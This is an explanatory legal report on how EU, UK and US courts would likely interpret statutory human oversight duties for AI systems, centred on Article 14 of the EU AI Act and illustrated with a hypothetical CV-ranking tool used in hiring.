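# How courts would read human oversight duties written into AI legislation

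## What do AI laws say about human oversight?

In AI law, human oversight means that people watch an automated system while it is in use and can correct, override or stop it. Legislatures in Europe, the United States and Asia have written such duties into statutes, using words like oversee, monitor, intervene, supervise and review. The most detailed duties are in the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its main oversight provision, Article 14, does not apply yet, and no court is known to have ruled on its merits. Predictions of how judges will read the duty therefore have to be based on its wording, general rules of interpretation, and judgments about other kinds of review and supervision.

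### Who does what under the AI Act

Suppose a software firm builds a tool that reads the applications for a job and ranks the applicants from most to least suitable. A supermarket chain licenses the tool to hire warehouse staff and has one of its recruiters check each ranking before anyone receives an invitation or a rejection.

The software firm is the provider. The definitions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, an annotated copy of the provision, define a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether paid or free. The supermarket chain is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority and in a professional setting. If the chain had written the software itself and used it under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer and would have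 the duties of both.

The recruiter is the overseer, which is this report's shorthand for the Act's phrase "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned". A natural person is a human being, not a company, so the chain cannot name only its personnel department as the overseer. On the Act's wording, it also could not give the job to a second AI system.

These duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party safety assessment under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I to the Act. It can also be high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as biometrics, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, border control and the administration of justice. The ranking tool belongs to the second group. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official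 overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider has in mind for it, as shown in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. So the firm's own brochure can help determine both whether its product is high-risk and what the recruiter has to guard against.

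### Articles 14 and 26(2)

Article 14 is mostly about design. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a high-risk system, expressly including its interface, must be built so that people can "effectively" oversee it for as long as it is in use. Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those that arise from proper use or "reasonably foreseeable misuse". With the ranking tool, the obvious risk is discrimination. If the instructions call for a look at every file, an obvious example of misuse is a recruiter who has one afternoon for four hundred applications, reads only the top twenty and rejects the rest.

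The third paragraph ties the amount of oversight to the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context, and it requires one or both of two kinds of measure. The provider can build a measure into the product where that is technically feasible, such as a screen that shows which parts of an application lowered a candidate's ranking. The provider can also identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that a second recruiter reads a sample of the rejected files. In both cases the provider has to work out the measure before the product goes on the market, so a firm that sells the tool with only the advice to "use human judgment" has probably not done what the paragraph requires.

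The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, from understanding the system's limits to stopping it. The list includes staying aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The fifth paragraph is a special rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. This is the only rule in Article 14 that requires a human check before a decision takes effect, and it does not cover the warehouse applicants.

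Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. At the supermarket chain, a trainee who does not understand the scores lacks competence, and an experienced recruiter whose manager forbids her to depart from the ranking lacks authority. A recruiter who gets thirty seconds per file arguably lacks support.

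Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint somebody suitable, but neither provision states outright that the recruiter has to examine any particular ranking, or examine it well. Other paragraphs of Article 26 narrow this gap by requiring deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use and to monitor the system on the basis of those instructions. How far they narrow it depends largely on what the provider chose to write in the instructions. Much of the argument about Article 14 is over whether and how a court will fill the rest of the gap by interpretation.

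### When the duties start

The rules for Annex III systems were originally to apply from 2 August 2026, and the last of the Act's rules from 2 August 2027. The EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was adopted on 8 July 2026 and published on 24 July. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including the recruitment tool, and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products. The other high-risk obligations are also postponed, including the deployer's duty to appoint an overseer. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

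The recitals, which are the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law, attribute the delay to technical standards, national authorities and product assessment arrangements that were not ready on time. This made compliance more work than the legislature had expected. The recitals also state that the changes do not reduce the level of protection. That statement may matter later, because a company that argues for a relaxed reading of Article 14 on the ground that the EU was simplifying its rules in 2026 will have to address it.

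The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, roughly the knowledge needed to use such systems sensibly. The 2026 regulation softened this to a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but it left the wording of Article 14 unchanged, including the word "effectively". Counsel will probably cite this contrast as evidence that lawmakers meant to keep the oversight duty strict. The evidence is limited, because political bargains leave many provisions untouched for no deep reason.

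### Can a human in the process take a system out of the high-risk class?

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May 2026, interpret Article 6, the provision that determines which systems are high-risk. As the law firm Arthur Cox summarises them, human involvement does not affect classification, because it cannot change a system's purpose or area of use. On this reading, the software firm could not avoid the high-risk class by arguing that its tool only advises and the recruiter decides. The law requires human oversight once a system is classified as high-risk.

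The Act's text seems to support this. If having an overseer removed a system from the high-risk class, Article 14 would stop applying whenever anyone complied with it. Article 6(3) separately exempts systems that do not significantly endanger people's health, safety or rights, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only do preparatory work for a human assessment. But that exemption never covers systems that profile individuals, and ranking job applicants by their personal records seems to require profiling them.

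Under the draft, the Commission would also treat several AI systems as one system if together they produce an output that materially influences a decision about an individual. A provider could not avoid the oversight duty by splitting the ranking tool into a harmless "extractor" and a harmless "sorter". The draft applies the same approach to agentic systems, which carry out chains of linked actions with little human input, when those actions serve a high-risk purpose.

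No final version of the guidelines seems to have been published yet. They cover only which systems are high-risk, and guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. Article 96 of the Act separately calls for Commission guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. It is unclear whether those exist yet, and until they do, providers have no official account of what "effectively" means.

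### Oversight wording in other laws

Other legislatures have used human involvement for quite different purposes, and the differences affect what a dispute in court would be about.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based "solely" on automated processing. Where an exception allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person has a right to human intervention by the controller, the body responsible for the data. Article 22 does not apply if a person takes a real part in making the decision.

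The supermarket chain therefore has two reasons to care what its recruiter does. Under the GDPR, it will want to show that she took part, so that Article 22 does not apply. Under the AI Act, it will have to show that she was competent, trained, authorised and supported, because her presence does not exempt it from that duty. A log of her clicks could serve as evidence on both points, and would hurt the chain on both if it showed that she spent two seconds on each applicant.

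British law started from the same GDPR text, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK version with new provisions. These treat a decision as solely automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The word "meaningful" is now in the UK statute, whereas EU law leaves that qualifier to courts and regulators.

California also uses human involvement to decide which systems its rules cover. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology take effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's consumer privacy law. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. The regulations set a three-part test for human involvement. A business covered by the rules must let people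 opt out of the automated process or, as DLA Piper (2026) also notes, offer an appeal to a human reviewer. In hiring, an employer need offer neither if it uses the tool solely to assess how well a candidate would perform and the tool does so without unlawful discrimination. A Californian version of the supermarket chain could therefore avoid offering an opt-out or appeal for two reasons, its recruiter's involvement and the tool's purpose.

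Another California statute, Senate Bill 1120 of 2024, covers health insurers that use software to review requests for treatment. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, and an algorithm may not deny care for lack of medical necessity. Because the statute specifies which professionals must make the decision, it leaves little room to argue about how involved a human must be.

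Colorado replaced its broad AI law before it took effect. The state passed the original law, Senate Bill 24-205, in 2024. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a new act that repeals and reenacts the earlier provisions, according to the official record of the bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new act's duties begin on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay that date, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan was still treating it as firm.

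Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), gives individuals a right to human review after a decision but imposes no general duty to oversee a system in operation. When an automated tool has materially influenced a decision that goes against someone, that person may request "meaningful human review and reconsideration", and the business must provide it "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, have enough information to understand the output and its limitations, and not "default to the system output". These requirements are strict, but the commercial reasonableness limit weakens the right, and a business whose review falls short will presumably rely on that limit.

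Industry is already contesting the definition. The state's attorney general must adopt implementing rules by 1 January 2027 and issued an interim draft on 6 October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the draft rule on human review goes further than the statute. Crenshaw says the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override. This summary leaves out the primary evidence and the ban on defaulting to the output, the two elements that concern how the reviewer behaves.

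Crenshaw has a stronger point about scope. Under the draft, if a decision-maker reviews an output about an individual and the decision agrees with it, the output is presumed to have materially influenced the decision. A recruiter who reads every file and independently reaches the same result as the software would trigger the presumption, even though agreement is poor evidence of influence when the software is usually right. The business would then have to rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information. So in Colorado, unlike under the Commission's draft, good human review can take a decision outside the law.

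South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the European model. Among other safeguards, it requires businesses that supply or use "high-impact" AI to arrange for human management and supervision of it. The statute itself leaves the details fairly open.

| Law | Operative words | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | People can "effectively" oversee the system; overseers have competence, training, authority and support | What provider and deployer must do |
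| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Decision based "solely on automated processing"; right to "human intervention" | Whether the restriction applies, and what the person can then demand |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "No meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision | Whether the safeguards for automated decisions apply |
| California, automated decision-making regulations | Significant decision made "without human involvement" | Whether the regulations apply |
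| California, Senate Bill 1120 (health insurers) | Medical necessity determined "only" by a licensed professional | Who must take the decision |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | "Meaningful human review", "to the extent commercially reasonable" | What a person can request after an adverse decision |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Human management and supervision of high-impact AI (in translation) | What the business must arrange |

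A judgment on one row does not apply directly to another. A court that finds "human involvement" under the Californian regulations has decided that those regulations do not apply, but it may have accepted fairly modest involvement and has not found that the oversight was effective.

### What courts have been asked so far

Two cases on the AI Act have reached the Court of Justice, both from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria. Both are requests for a preliminary ruling, in which a national court pauses its own case and asks for a binding interpretation of EU law. They centre on Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when they are affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output. Human checking comes up in both cases, though the Sofia court did not ask directly about Article 14 in either.

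Case C-806/24 began when a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid phone bills. The customer replied that the company calculated its charges automatically and had to explain how. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington & Burling, the Bulgarian court sent 17 questions to the Court of Justice of the EU on 25 November 2024. One is whether the consumer can request human review of an automated decision, and whether a judge has to carry out that review in court proceedings.

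The second case, C-245/25, goes further into what a human check consists of. Two insurers, DZI and Lev Ins, are in dispute, and the court's expert produced a report with software that uses automated or AI-generated results. The expert had adapted the software to European standards and checked its calculations against professional knowledge. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* reproduces the ten questions. Several concern whether the expert must have verified the result manually against the facts, whether reviewing the output and changing the default settings is enough, and whether the expert must account for every calculation in the algorithm. A court will one day face similar questions about the recruiter and her rankings.

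It is doubtful that the Court of Justice will answer them. Article 86 concerns explanations and contains no rule on human verification, so the Bulgarian court has had to read a "principle of human oversight" into it. The systems may not be high-risk either. Telephone billing does not clearly fit any heading of Annex III. The heading on justice covers systems intended for use by a judicial authority or on its behalf, and EU Law Radar concludes that on a literal reading an expert's calculation software falls outside it, though the risks of error and opacity are much the same whoever runs the program. Article 86 also did not yet apply when either request was made. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, considers that neither case can succeed under Article 86, at least for now.

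Both cases were still undecided when Smith wrote in late May 2026, and no judgment in either has surfaced since. Smith believes they are the first cases before any EU court to invoke the Act's substantive provisions directly. No national court is known to have based a decision on Article 14 or Article 26, which is unsurprising because neither article yet binds providers or deployers. The most likely outcome is that the Court in Luxembourg will decide both references on scope, timing or admissibility and say little about what a human check must involve.

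Even a narrow judgment in C-245/25 could bring the first Article 14 case forward. The ninth question in the case is whether a national court may request an interpretation of provisions that are in force but not yet applicable, if their legal effects bear on a pending case. If the answer is yes, a judge with a suitable dispute would not have to wait until December 2027 to refer a question on Article 14.

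## How do courts decide what a disputed word in a law means?

The AI Act does not define "oversee" or "effectively". A judge who has to apply those words to the supermarket chain's recruiter will turn to canons of interpretation, the accepted rules and presumptions courts use to settle what a legal text means. These canons leave judges a good deal of choice. The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn made this point in 1950 by printing more than two dozen canons next to opposing canons that courts had also accepted. So the canons help predict which arguments a court will take seriously, but they seldom decide a case by themselves.

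### Wording, context and purpose in the Court of Justice

The Court of Justice interprets a provision by looking at its wording, its context and the objectives of the rules it belongs to. The usual citation is Merck (Case 292/82, 1983). The wording of Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. The context includes the list of things an overseer must be able to do and the deployer's duties in Article 26. The second paragraph of Article 14 states the purpose, which is to prevent or minimise risks. EU legislation often states its aims only in the recitals, so stating this one in the binding text should give arguments from purpose more weight than usual.

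Bajčić, a legal scholar at the University of Rijeka, writes that the Court of Justice of the European Union gives literal interpretation less weight than other higher courts do. Bajčić finds this unsurprising because EU laws exist in many equally authentic languages.

Lawyers already apply these methods to AI texts. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital policy department, uses them to interpret one commitment in the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The report is not legally binding. In the code, "risk oversight" is one of four responsibilities that a company has to allocate when it manages systemic risk. That is a different job from watching a ranking tool in use. Because the context differs, a definition of "oversight" taken from the code would be a poor guide to Article 14.

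Under the principle of effectiveness, or effet utile, if a provision is open to several readings and only one keeps it effective, the Court prefers that one. In Saarland (Case 187/87, 1988), the Euratom Treaty required France to send the Commission data on its plans for disposing of radioactive waste, so that the Commission could give an opinion. France sent the data for its Cattenom nuclear plant after it had authorised the discharges. The treaty did not expressly require France to send the data before authorising them, but the Court held that it had to, because an opinion that arrives after the decision can hardly influence it.

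A rejected applicant could cite Saarland against a supermarket chain that sends out rejections overnight and lets the recruiter look at the ranking the next morning. The case is less clearly helpful if the recruiter looks at the ranking in time but barely reads it. Courts use the principle of effectiveness to choose among readings that the text allows, and the chain would argue that a duty to examine each ranking properly adds to the text.

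### Twenty-four languages and one set of concepts

EU law does not in principle define its concepts by reference to national legal systems unless the text expressly provides for that, according to a summary of the EMU Tabac judgment (C-296/95, 1998) on the legal database Lexploria. The case concerned British smokers who bought cheap Luxembourg tobacco through an agent. They could avoid British duty only if they had acquired the tobacco for their own use and transported it themselves. English law often treats an agent's acts as the client's own, but the Court refused to apply that idea to the EU rule, and the smokers lost.

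A German or Irish court therefore could not simply give "oversee" the meaning that supervision has in its own employment law. National judgments about supervising staff can be useful in an Article 14 case, but only as analogies.

All language versions of an EU law have equal authority. In the leading case, *Srl CILFIT v Ministero Della Sanita* (C-283/81, 1982), the Court held that interpreting an EU provision "involves a comparison of the different language versions". In *EMU Tabac*, the Court refused to ignore the Danish and Greek texts, which were the clearest against the smokers in the case. The smokers' lawyers had suggested ignoring them because the two countries had only about 5% of the EU's population.

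When the language versions diverge, the Court goes by the purpose and general scheme of the rules, according to another Lexploria summary, of a case about a deadline for reporting milk deliveries. An argument over whether the French "contrôle humain" demands more than the English "oversight" would therefore probably become one about purpose. This can disadvantage a company that relied on the text in its own language. Mańko (2016), in *Multilingualism, Divergent Authentic Versions of a Legal Rule and Legitimate Expectations*, proposes letting individuals use their own version as a defence, especially in tax, customs and criminal cases. The Court has not adopted this as a general rule.

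CILFIT also affects who will decide what Article 14 means. It confirmed that national courts of last instance must refer questions of EU interpretation to the European Court of Justice. Such a court may answer a question itself only if the answer is obvious and it is convinced that the European Court of Justice and the courts of every other EU country would find the same answer just as obvious. It is hard to see how any court could be convinced of that about "effectively". The first Article 14 dispute to reach a national court of last instance will therefore probably go to the European Court of Justice, if an earlier one has not.

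### Recitals and fundamental rights

Recitals can explain a provision but cannot change it. In Nilsson (C-162/97, 1998) the Court held that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify a departure from the act's provisions. Recital 91 of the AI Act refers to overseers who have the competence, training and authority "to properly fulfil those tasks". An applicant can cite this as a sign that the legislature expected overseers to do the job well. But if the Court concludes that Article 26(2) requires only the appointment and support of a suitable person, the recital cannot add a second duty.

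The Court also reads legislation in line with the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights. In Ligue des droits humains (C-817/19, 2022), a case about screening air passengers' data, it confirmed that if a text has more than one possible meaning, the one consistent with the Charter should prevail. The warehouse applicants would most obviously rely on the rights to non-discrimination and data protection, which both support a strict reading of the oversight duty. The supermarket's lawyers can also cite the Charter, because it protects the freedom to conduct a business and allows criminal punishment only for acts that were already offences at the time.

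### What weight do guidelines and technical standards have?

Commission guidelines do not bind courts, but judges cannot ignore them. In Grimaldi (C-322/88, 1989), a worker in Belgium relied on Commission recommendations about occupational diseases to claim compensation. The Court held that the recommendations gave him no enforceable right, but that national courts had to take them into consideration, particularly where they supplemented binding EU rules. Courts would probably treat guidelines on Article 14 similarly, though Grimaldi was about formal recommendations. A judge would have to consider the Commission's view of "effectively" but could reject it.

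Harmonised standards have a stronger position. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a product that complies with one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption starts when the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The European Commission (2026) applied this rule in July to standards on digital product passports. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, has reminded the Commission that it must verify that a standard satisfies the requirements it is meant to cover before publishing its reference. Under the AI Act, the presumption covers the requirements for the system itself. A standard on human oversight would therefore help the software firm much more than the supermarket chain, whose duties are in Article 26.

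Private bodies write these standards, so it was unclear whether the Court could interpret them until James Elliott (C-613/14, 2016). An Irish builder had bought crushed rock for a youth centre in Dublin under a contract that required the rock to meet a harmonised standard. The rock swelled and damaged the building. The Court held that it could interpret the standard because a harmonised standard is part of EU law once its reference is in the Official Journal. It also held that the presumption of compliance did not settle the contract claim. By analogy, if the supermarket chain sued the software firm over a useless oversight screen, the firm could not win just by pointing to its compliance with the standard.

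### Where the oversight standard stands

No harmonised standard on human oversight exists yet. The original plan was to cover it in the first part of a standard, along with logging and transparency, according to a project entry from ISS, the Serbian standards institute. The European committee responsible, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, has since split the work, and Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists the three subjects as separate drafts.

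The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out in May for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. Transparency is now Part 2, according to StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework*. Human oversight is Part 3 (prEN 18229-3). The German standards body, DIN, published that part as a draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. No result of the enquiry has appeared.

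The remaining steps could be quick. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the standards bodies agreed that key AI drafts could be published directly after a positive enquiry vote, without the usual formal vote. A different standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has already completed the process. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that its reference was in the Official Journal, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. The Luxembourg data sheet had listed EN 18286 as published in July, so the last step took around three months. At that pace, the oversight standard could be in place before December 2027 if the vote is positive and the Commission raises no serious objection.

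The draft's table of contents, available from DIN, suggests some of what a court might have to interpret. It has separate headings for disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and moving the system to a safe state. Other headings cover testing for automation bias, overload, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The draft divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention triggered by an alert, and retrospective review.

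Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system while it is in use, but a provider might argue that a monthly review of old rankings is enough because the standard recognises retrospective review. The Court could reject that argument by reading the standard in light of the Act, since an approved standard can create a presumption of compliance but cannot lower the legal requirement.

There is also some unease about how these standards are developed. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness on 27 November 2026. The German edition of the oversight draft costs at least €105.20. In Public.Resource.Org (C-588/21 P, 2024), the Court held that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they are part of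 EU law.

### Can a court punish someone for breaking a vague rule?

A company facing a fine will answer these arguments from purpose with the principle that authorities may punish people only under rules that were clear beforehand. A large company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In Könecke (Case 117/83, 1984) the Court held that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. The word "effectively" looks vulnerable to this argument.

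The shipping industry made a similar argument in Intertanko (C-308/06). An EU directive required Member States to penalise pollution from ships if someone caused it "with intent, recklessly or by serious negligence", but did not define serious negligence. Associations of tanker and cargo shipowners objected that their members could not tell how strict the rule was. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2008) rejected that objection.

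They accepted the principle that rules must be clear and precise, and that those creating offences must define them clearly. But a rule meets this requirement if people can know what will make them liable from its wording and, if need be, "with the assistance of the courts' interpretation of it".

The judges then gave several reasons why "serious negligence" passed. The term has to cover an indeterminate number of situations, which no legislature could list in advance. Every Member State's legal system already used the concept of negligence. The judges also defined the term themselves, as an unintentional act or omission that patently breaches a duty of care the person should and could have met given their "attributes, knowledge, abilities and individual situation". Finally, each Member State had to turn the directive into national law, which would contain the actual definition of the offence.

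Some of this fits Article 14 well, since nobody could list every way of overseeing a ranking tool, a medical scanner and a border control system. Other parts fit badly, because negligence has a long history in national law and effective oversight of software has almost none. The AI Act is also a regulation, which applies directly, so Member States set the rules on penalties but do not redefine the duty. But Article 14 states its purpose and lists what the overseer must be able to do, while the pollution directive gave no comparable guidance on "serious negligence".

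Intertanko makes it unlikely that the Court would strike down Article 14 for vagueness. It would more likely keep the disputed word and define it, as it did in 2008. That could still partly protect the company, because the 2008 definition limited liability for negligence to patent breaches. A recruiter who never opened a file would clearly be in breach under such a test, but one who read the files quickly and missed a pattern of discrimination that a statistician would have found might not be.

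In Dansk Rørindustri (C-189/02 P, 2005), an appeal by members of a cartel, the Court accepted that a new and unforeseeable interpretation of an offence cannot justify punishing earlier conduct. It added that businesses should take legal advice and weigh their risks with special care. The first deployer fined under a demanding reading of "effectively" would have a respectable argument that the reading was unforeseeable, but later deployers would not, because the reading would already be public.

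### Purposive reading in UK courts

UK courts also read statutes in light of their purpose, within limits set by the words. In Quintavalle (2003), the House of Lords applied a 1990 Act that defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete". Scientists had since found a way to create embryos by cloning, without fertilisation. The Lords held that the Act covered these embryos, because Parliament had meant to regulate live human embryos created outside the body and could not have foreseen the new technique. In R (O) v Home Secretary (2022), the Supreme Court emphasised the text more. It treated Parliament's words as the primary source of meaning and said that, when those words are clear, outside material such as explanatory notes cannot displace them.

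The UK's 2025 data law uses the phrase "meaningful human involvement", which is open enough that the law's purpose matters a great deal in interpreting it. A judge could reasonably ask whether the recruiter gave the application any real consideration, but could not read the phrase as imposing a general duty to watch the system in operation, since nothing in the words supports that. UK courts may have regard to Court of Justice judgments given since the end of 2020 but are not bound by them. Ministers can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, which would leave less for judges to interpret.

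### The American canons

Federal courts in the United States start from the ordinary meaning of the words, and often decide on that basis alone. In Taniguchi v. Kan Pacific Saipan (2012), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a law on the costs of "interpreters" covered the translation of documents. The justices consulted many dictionaries and concluded that an interpreter is ordinarily someone who translates speech. Dictionaries would be little help with "oversee", because they define it both as watching and as supervising.

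The rule against surplus words, under which courts try to give every word some effect, would probably help an applicant more. Duncan v. Walker (2001) concerned a law that paused a deadline during "State post-conviction or other collateral review". The Supreme Court held that federal review did not pause the deadline, partly because counting it would have left the word "State" with no effect. In an oversight clause, "effectively" or "meaningful" would likewise have to add something to "oversee" or "review", though the rule does not settle how much.

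Courts also interpret a word by the words around it. In Yates v. United States (2015), a fisherman had his undersized catch thrown overboard to get rid of the evidence. Prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying any "record, document, or tangible object". A plurality of four justices relied partly on the words "record" and "document" to read "tangible object" as something that stores information, so the law did not cover fish. By the same reasoning, "oversee" suggests activity when it appears alongside "intervene" and "override", and something more passive alongside "log" and "record".

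Under the whole-act rule, a judge reads each provision as part of the complete statute. In King v. Burwell (2015), the text referred to an exchange "established by the State", but the Supreme Court let people claim tax credits for insurance bought on a federal exchange because excluding those purchases would have undermined the rest of the health care law. So American judges sometimes reason from purpose. Courts also presume, following Russello v. United States (1983), that a legislature acted deliberately if it put a requirement in one section and left it out of another. This related presumption often favors a more literal reading.

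Lenity is the American counterpart of the principle that penal rules must be clear. Under this rule, which the Supreme Court applied in United States v. Bass (1971), courts read a criminal law in the accused's favour if it remains ambiguous after all other methods of interpretation have failed. Most American AI statutes carry civil penalties, so lenity will seldom matter to an employer. The constitutional requirement of fair notice is more useful. In FCC v. Fox (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings of indecency against broadcasters because the regulator had not warned them that a single expletive or a moment of nudity could break the rules. But in Hoffman Estates v. Flipside (1982), the Court had accepted that civil and business regulation can be vaguer than criminal law, partly because companies can be expected to check the rules before they act.

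Regulators' views now carry less weight in federal court. In Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), the Supreme Court overruled Chevron (1984), which had required judges to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now find the best reading themselves. They may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, and they must respect any power to fill in details that Congress has given it. If Congress passed a law requiring "human oversight" of AI and left the phrase undefined, a court would weigh an agency's explanation of it alongside other arguments.

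The rules above apply to federal courts interpreting federal statutes, but most American oversight laws are state laws. State courts follow their own rules, and Loper Bright does not bind them on state law. A Colorado statute requires judges to presume that every part of a law is meant to have effect. If a law is ambiguous, they may also consider its object, the consequences of each reading and how officials have applied it. A Colorado judge who finds "meaningful human review" ambiguous could therefore reason rather like a judge at the EU's Court of Justice. California courts give an agency's view more or less weight depending on the circumstances, under Yamaha v. State Board of Equalization (1998).

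### One clause, two courts

Suppose an EU regulation and a US federal statute both required that "a natural person shall effectively oversee the system while it is in use", and both had a separate section requiring two people to confirm every biometric match. Suppose also that a recruiter who uses the system has the right training and authority, spends thirty seconds on each file and has never departed from the system's ranking.

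The Court of Justice would probably start with the purpose of the oversight. If that purpose is to prevent discrimination, a glance that could not detect discrimination does little to achieve it, so the Court would probably tell the national court to consider how much time she had, what information was on her screen and what she did with it. The biometric section would be only a minor obstacle to this reading, because the Court could treat it as an extra safeguard for an especially dangerous use.

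A US federal judge would probably give that section more weight, as evidence that Congress knew how to require a check of each output and chose not to for hiring. The judge would still have to give the word "effectively" some meaning, so the employer would need to show that the recruiter could follow what the system was doing and step in. Many judges would leave any further requirement to Congress, though one who followed King v. Burwell might require more.

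More detailed wording would shrink the difference and could even reverse it. If the clause barred the overseer from defaulting to the system's output, as Colorado's law does for its reviewers, the American judge could find a breach from the text and the overseer's record of decisions, without considering the law's purpose. The Court of Justice, with only the word "effectively" to interpret, might be slower to allow a fine on the same facts.

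## What does the EU AI Act require an overseer to be able to do?

Most of the verbs in Article 14 describe abilities. Article 14(4) requires the software firm to supply its ranking tool so that the supermarket's recruiter is "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do the things listed in points (a) to (e). The firm can be in breach if the tool makes one of those things impossible, even if the recruiter never tries to do it.

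### The verbs in order

To oversee something ordinarily means to watch over it with some responsibility for how it turns out. This meaning fits Article 14 better than mere watching, because the aim of oversight under the second paragraph is to prevent or minimise risks. Recital 73, which explains the article, adds that people should be able to ensure that a system is used as intended and that its impacts are addressed over its lifecycle. A tool that lets someone see the rankings but not affect what happens next allows only watching, so it would probably fail under the first paragraph alone.

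Point (a) requires that the overseer can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system. Because the duty covers only what is "relevant", the recruiter does not need to know how the model works internally, but she does need to know if it scores people badly because of gaps in their work history. She must also be able to "duly monitor its operation". Monitoring can be passive, but the clause also mentions "detecting and addressing anomalies", so she needs some way to get faults dealt with.

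Point (b) has the weakest wording, since it requires that the overseer be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, and a software firm cannot build awareness into its product. The word "remain" suggests that one warning in the manual is not enough, and recital 73 calls for mechanisms that guide and inform the overseer. In non-binding guidance, AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, recommends a "forced error" mode that gives staff deliberately wrong outputs to see whether they notice. For example, a smart insulin pump would propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor would have to reject it and enter the right one. The agency wants this mode confined to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real one.

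Point (c) requires that the overseer be able to "correctly interpret" the output. This means understanding what the output means, which is separate from judging whether it is right. Suppose a score of 80 means that a candidate outranks 80% of this batch of applicants. A recruiter who reads it as an 80% chance of success in the job has misinterpreted an accurate output. Point (c) gives interpretation tools as an example of what can help. One kind AESIA recommends is the counterfactual explanation, which shows what change would have altered the result. For example, it might show the recruiter that a forklift licence would have moved a candidate up forty places.

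Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system "or to otherwise disregard, override or reverse the output". These verbs apply at different moments. The recruiter disregards a ranking by ignoring it, overrides it by putting her own decision in its place, and reverses it by undoing a rejection that has already gone out.

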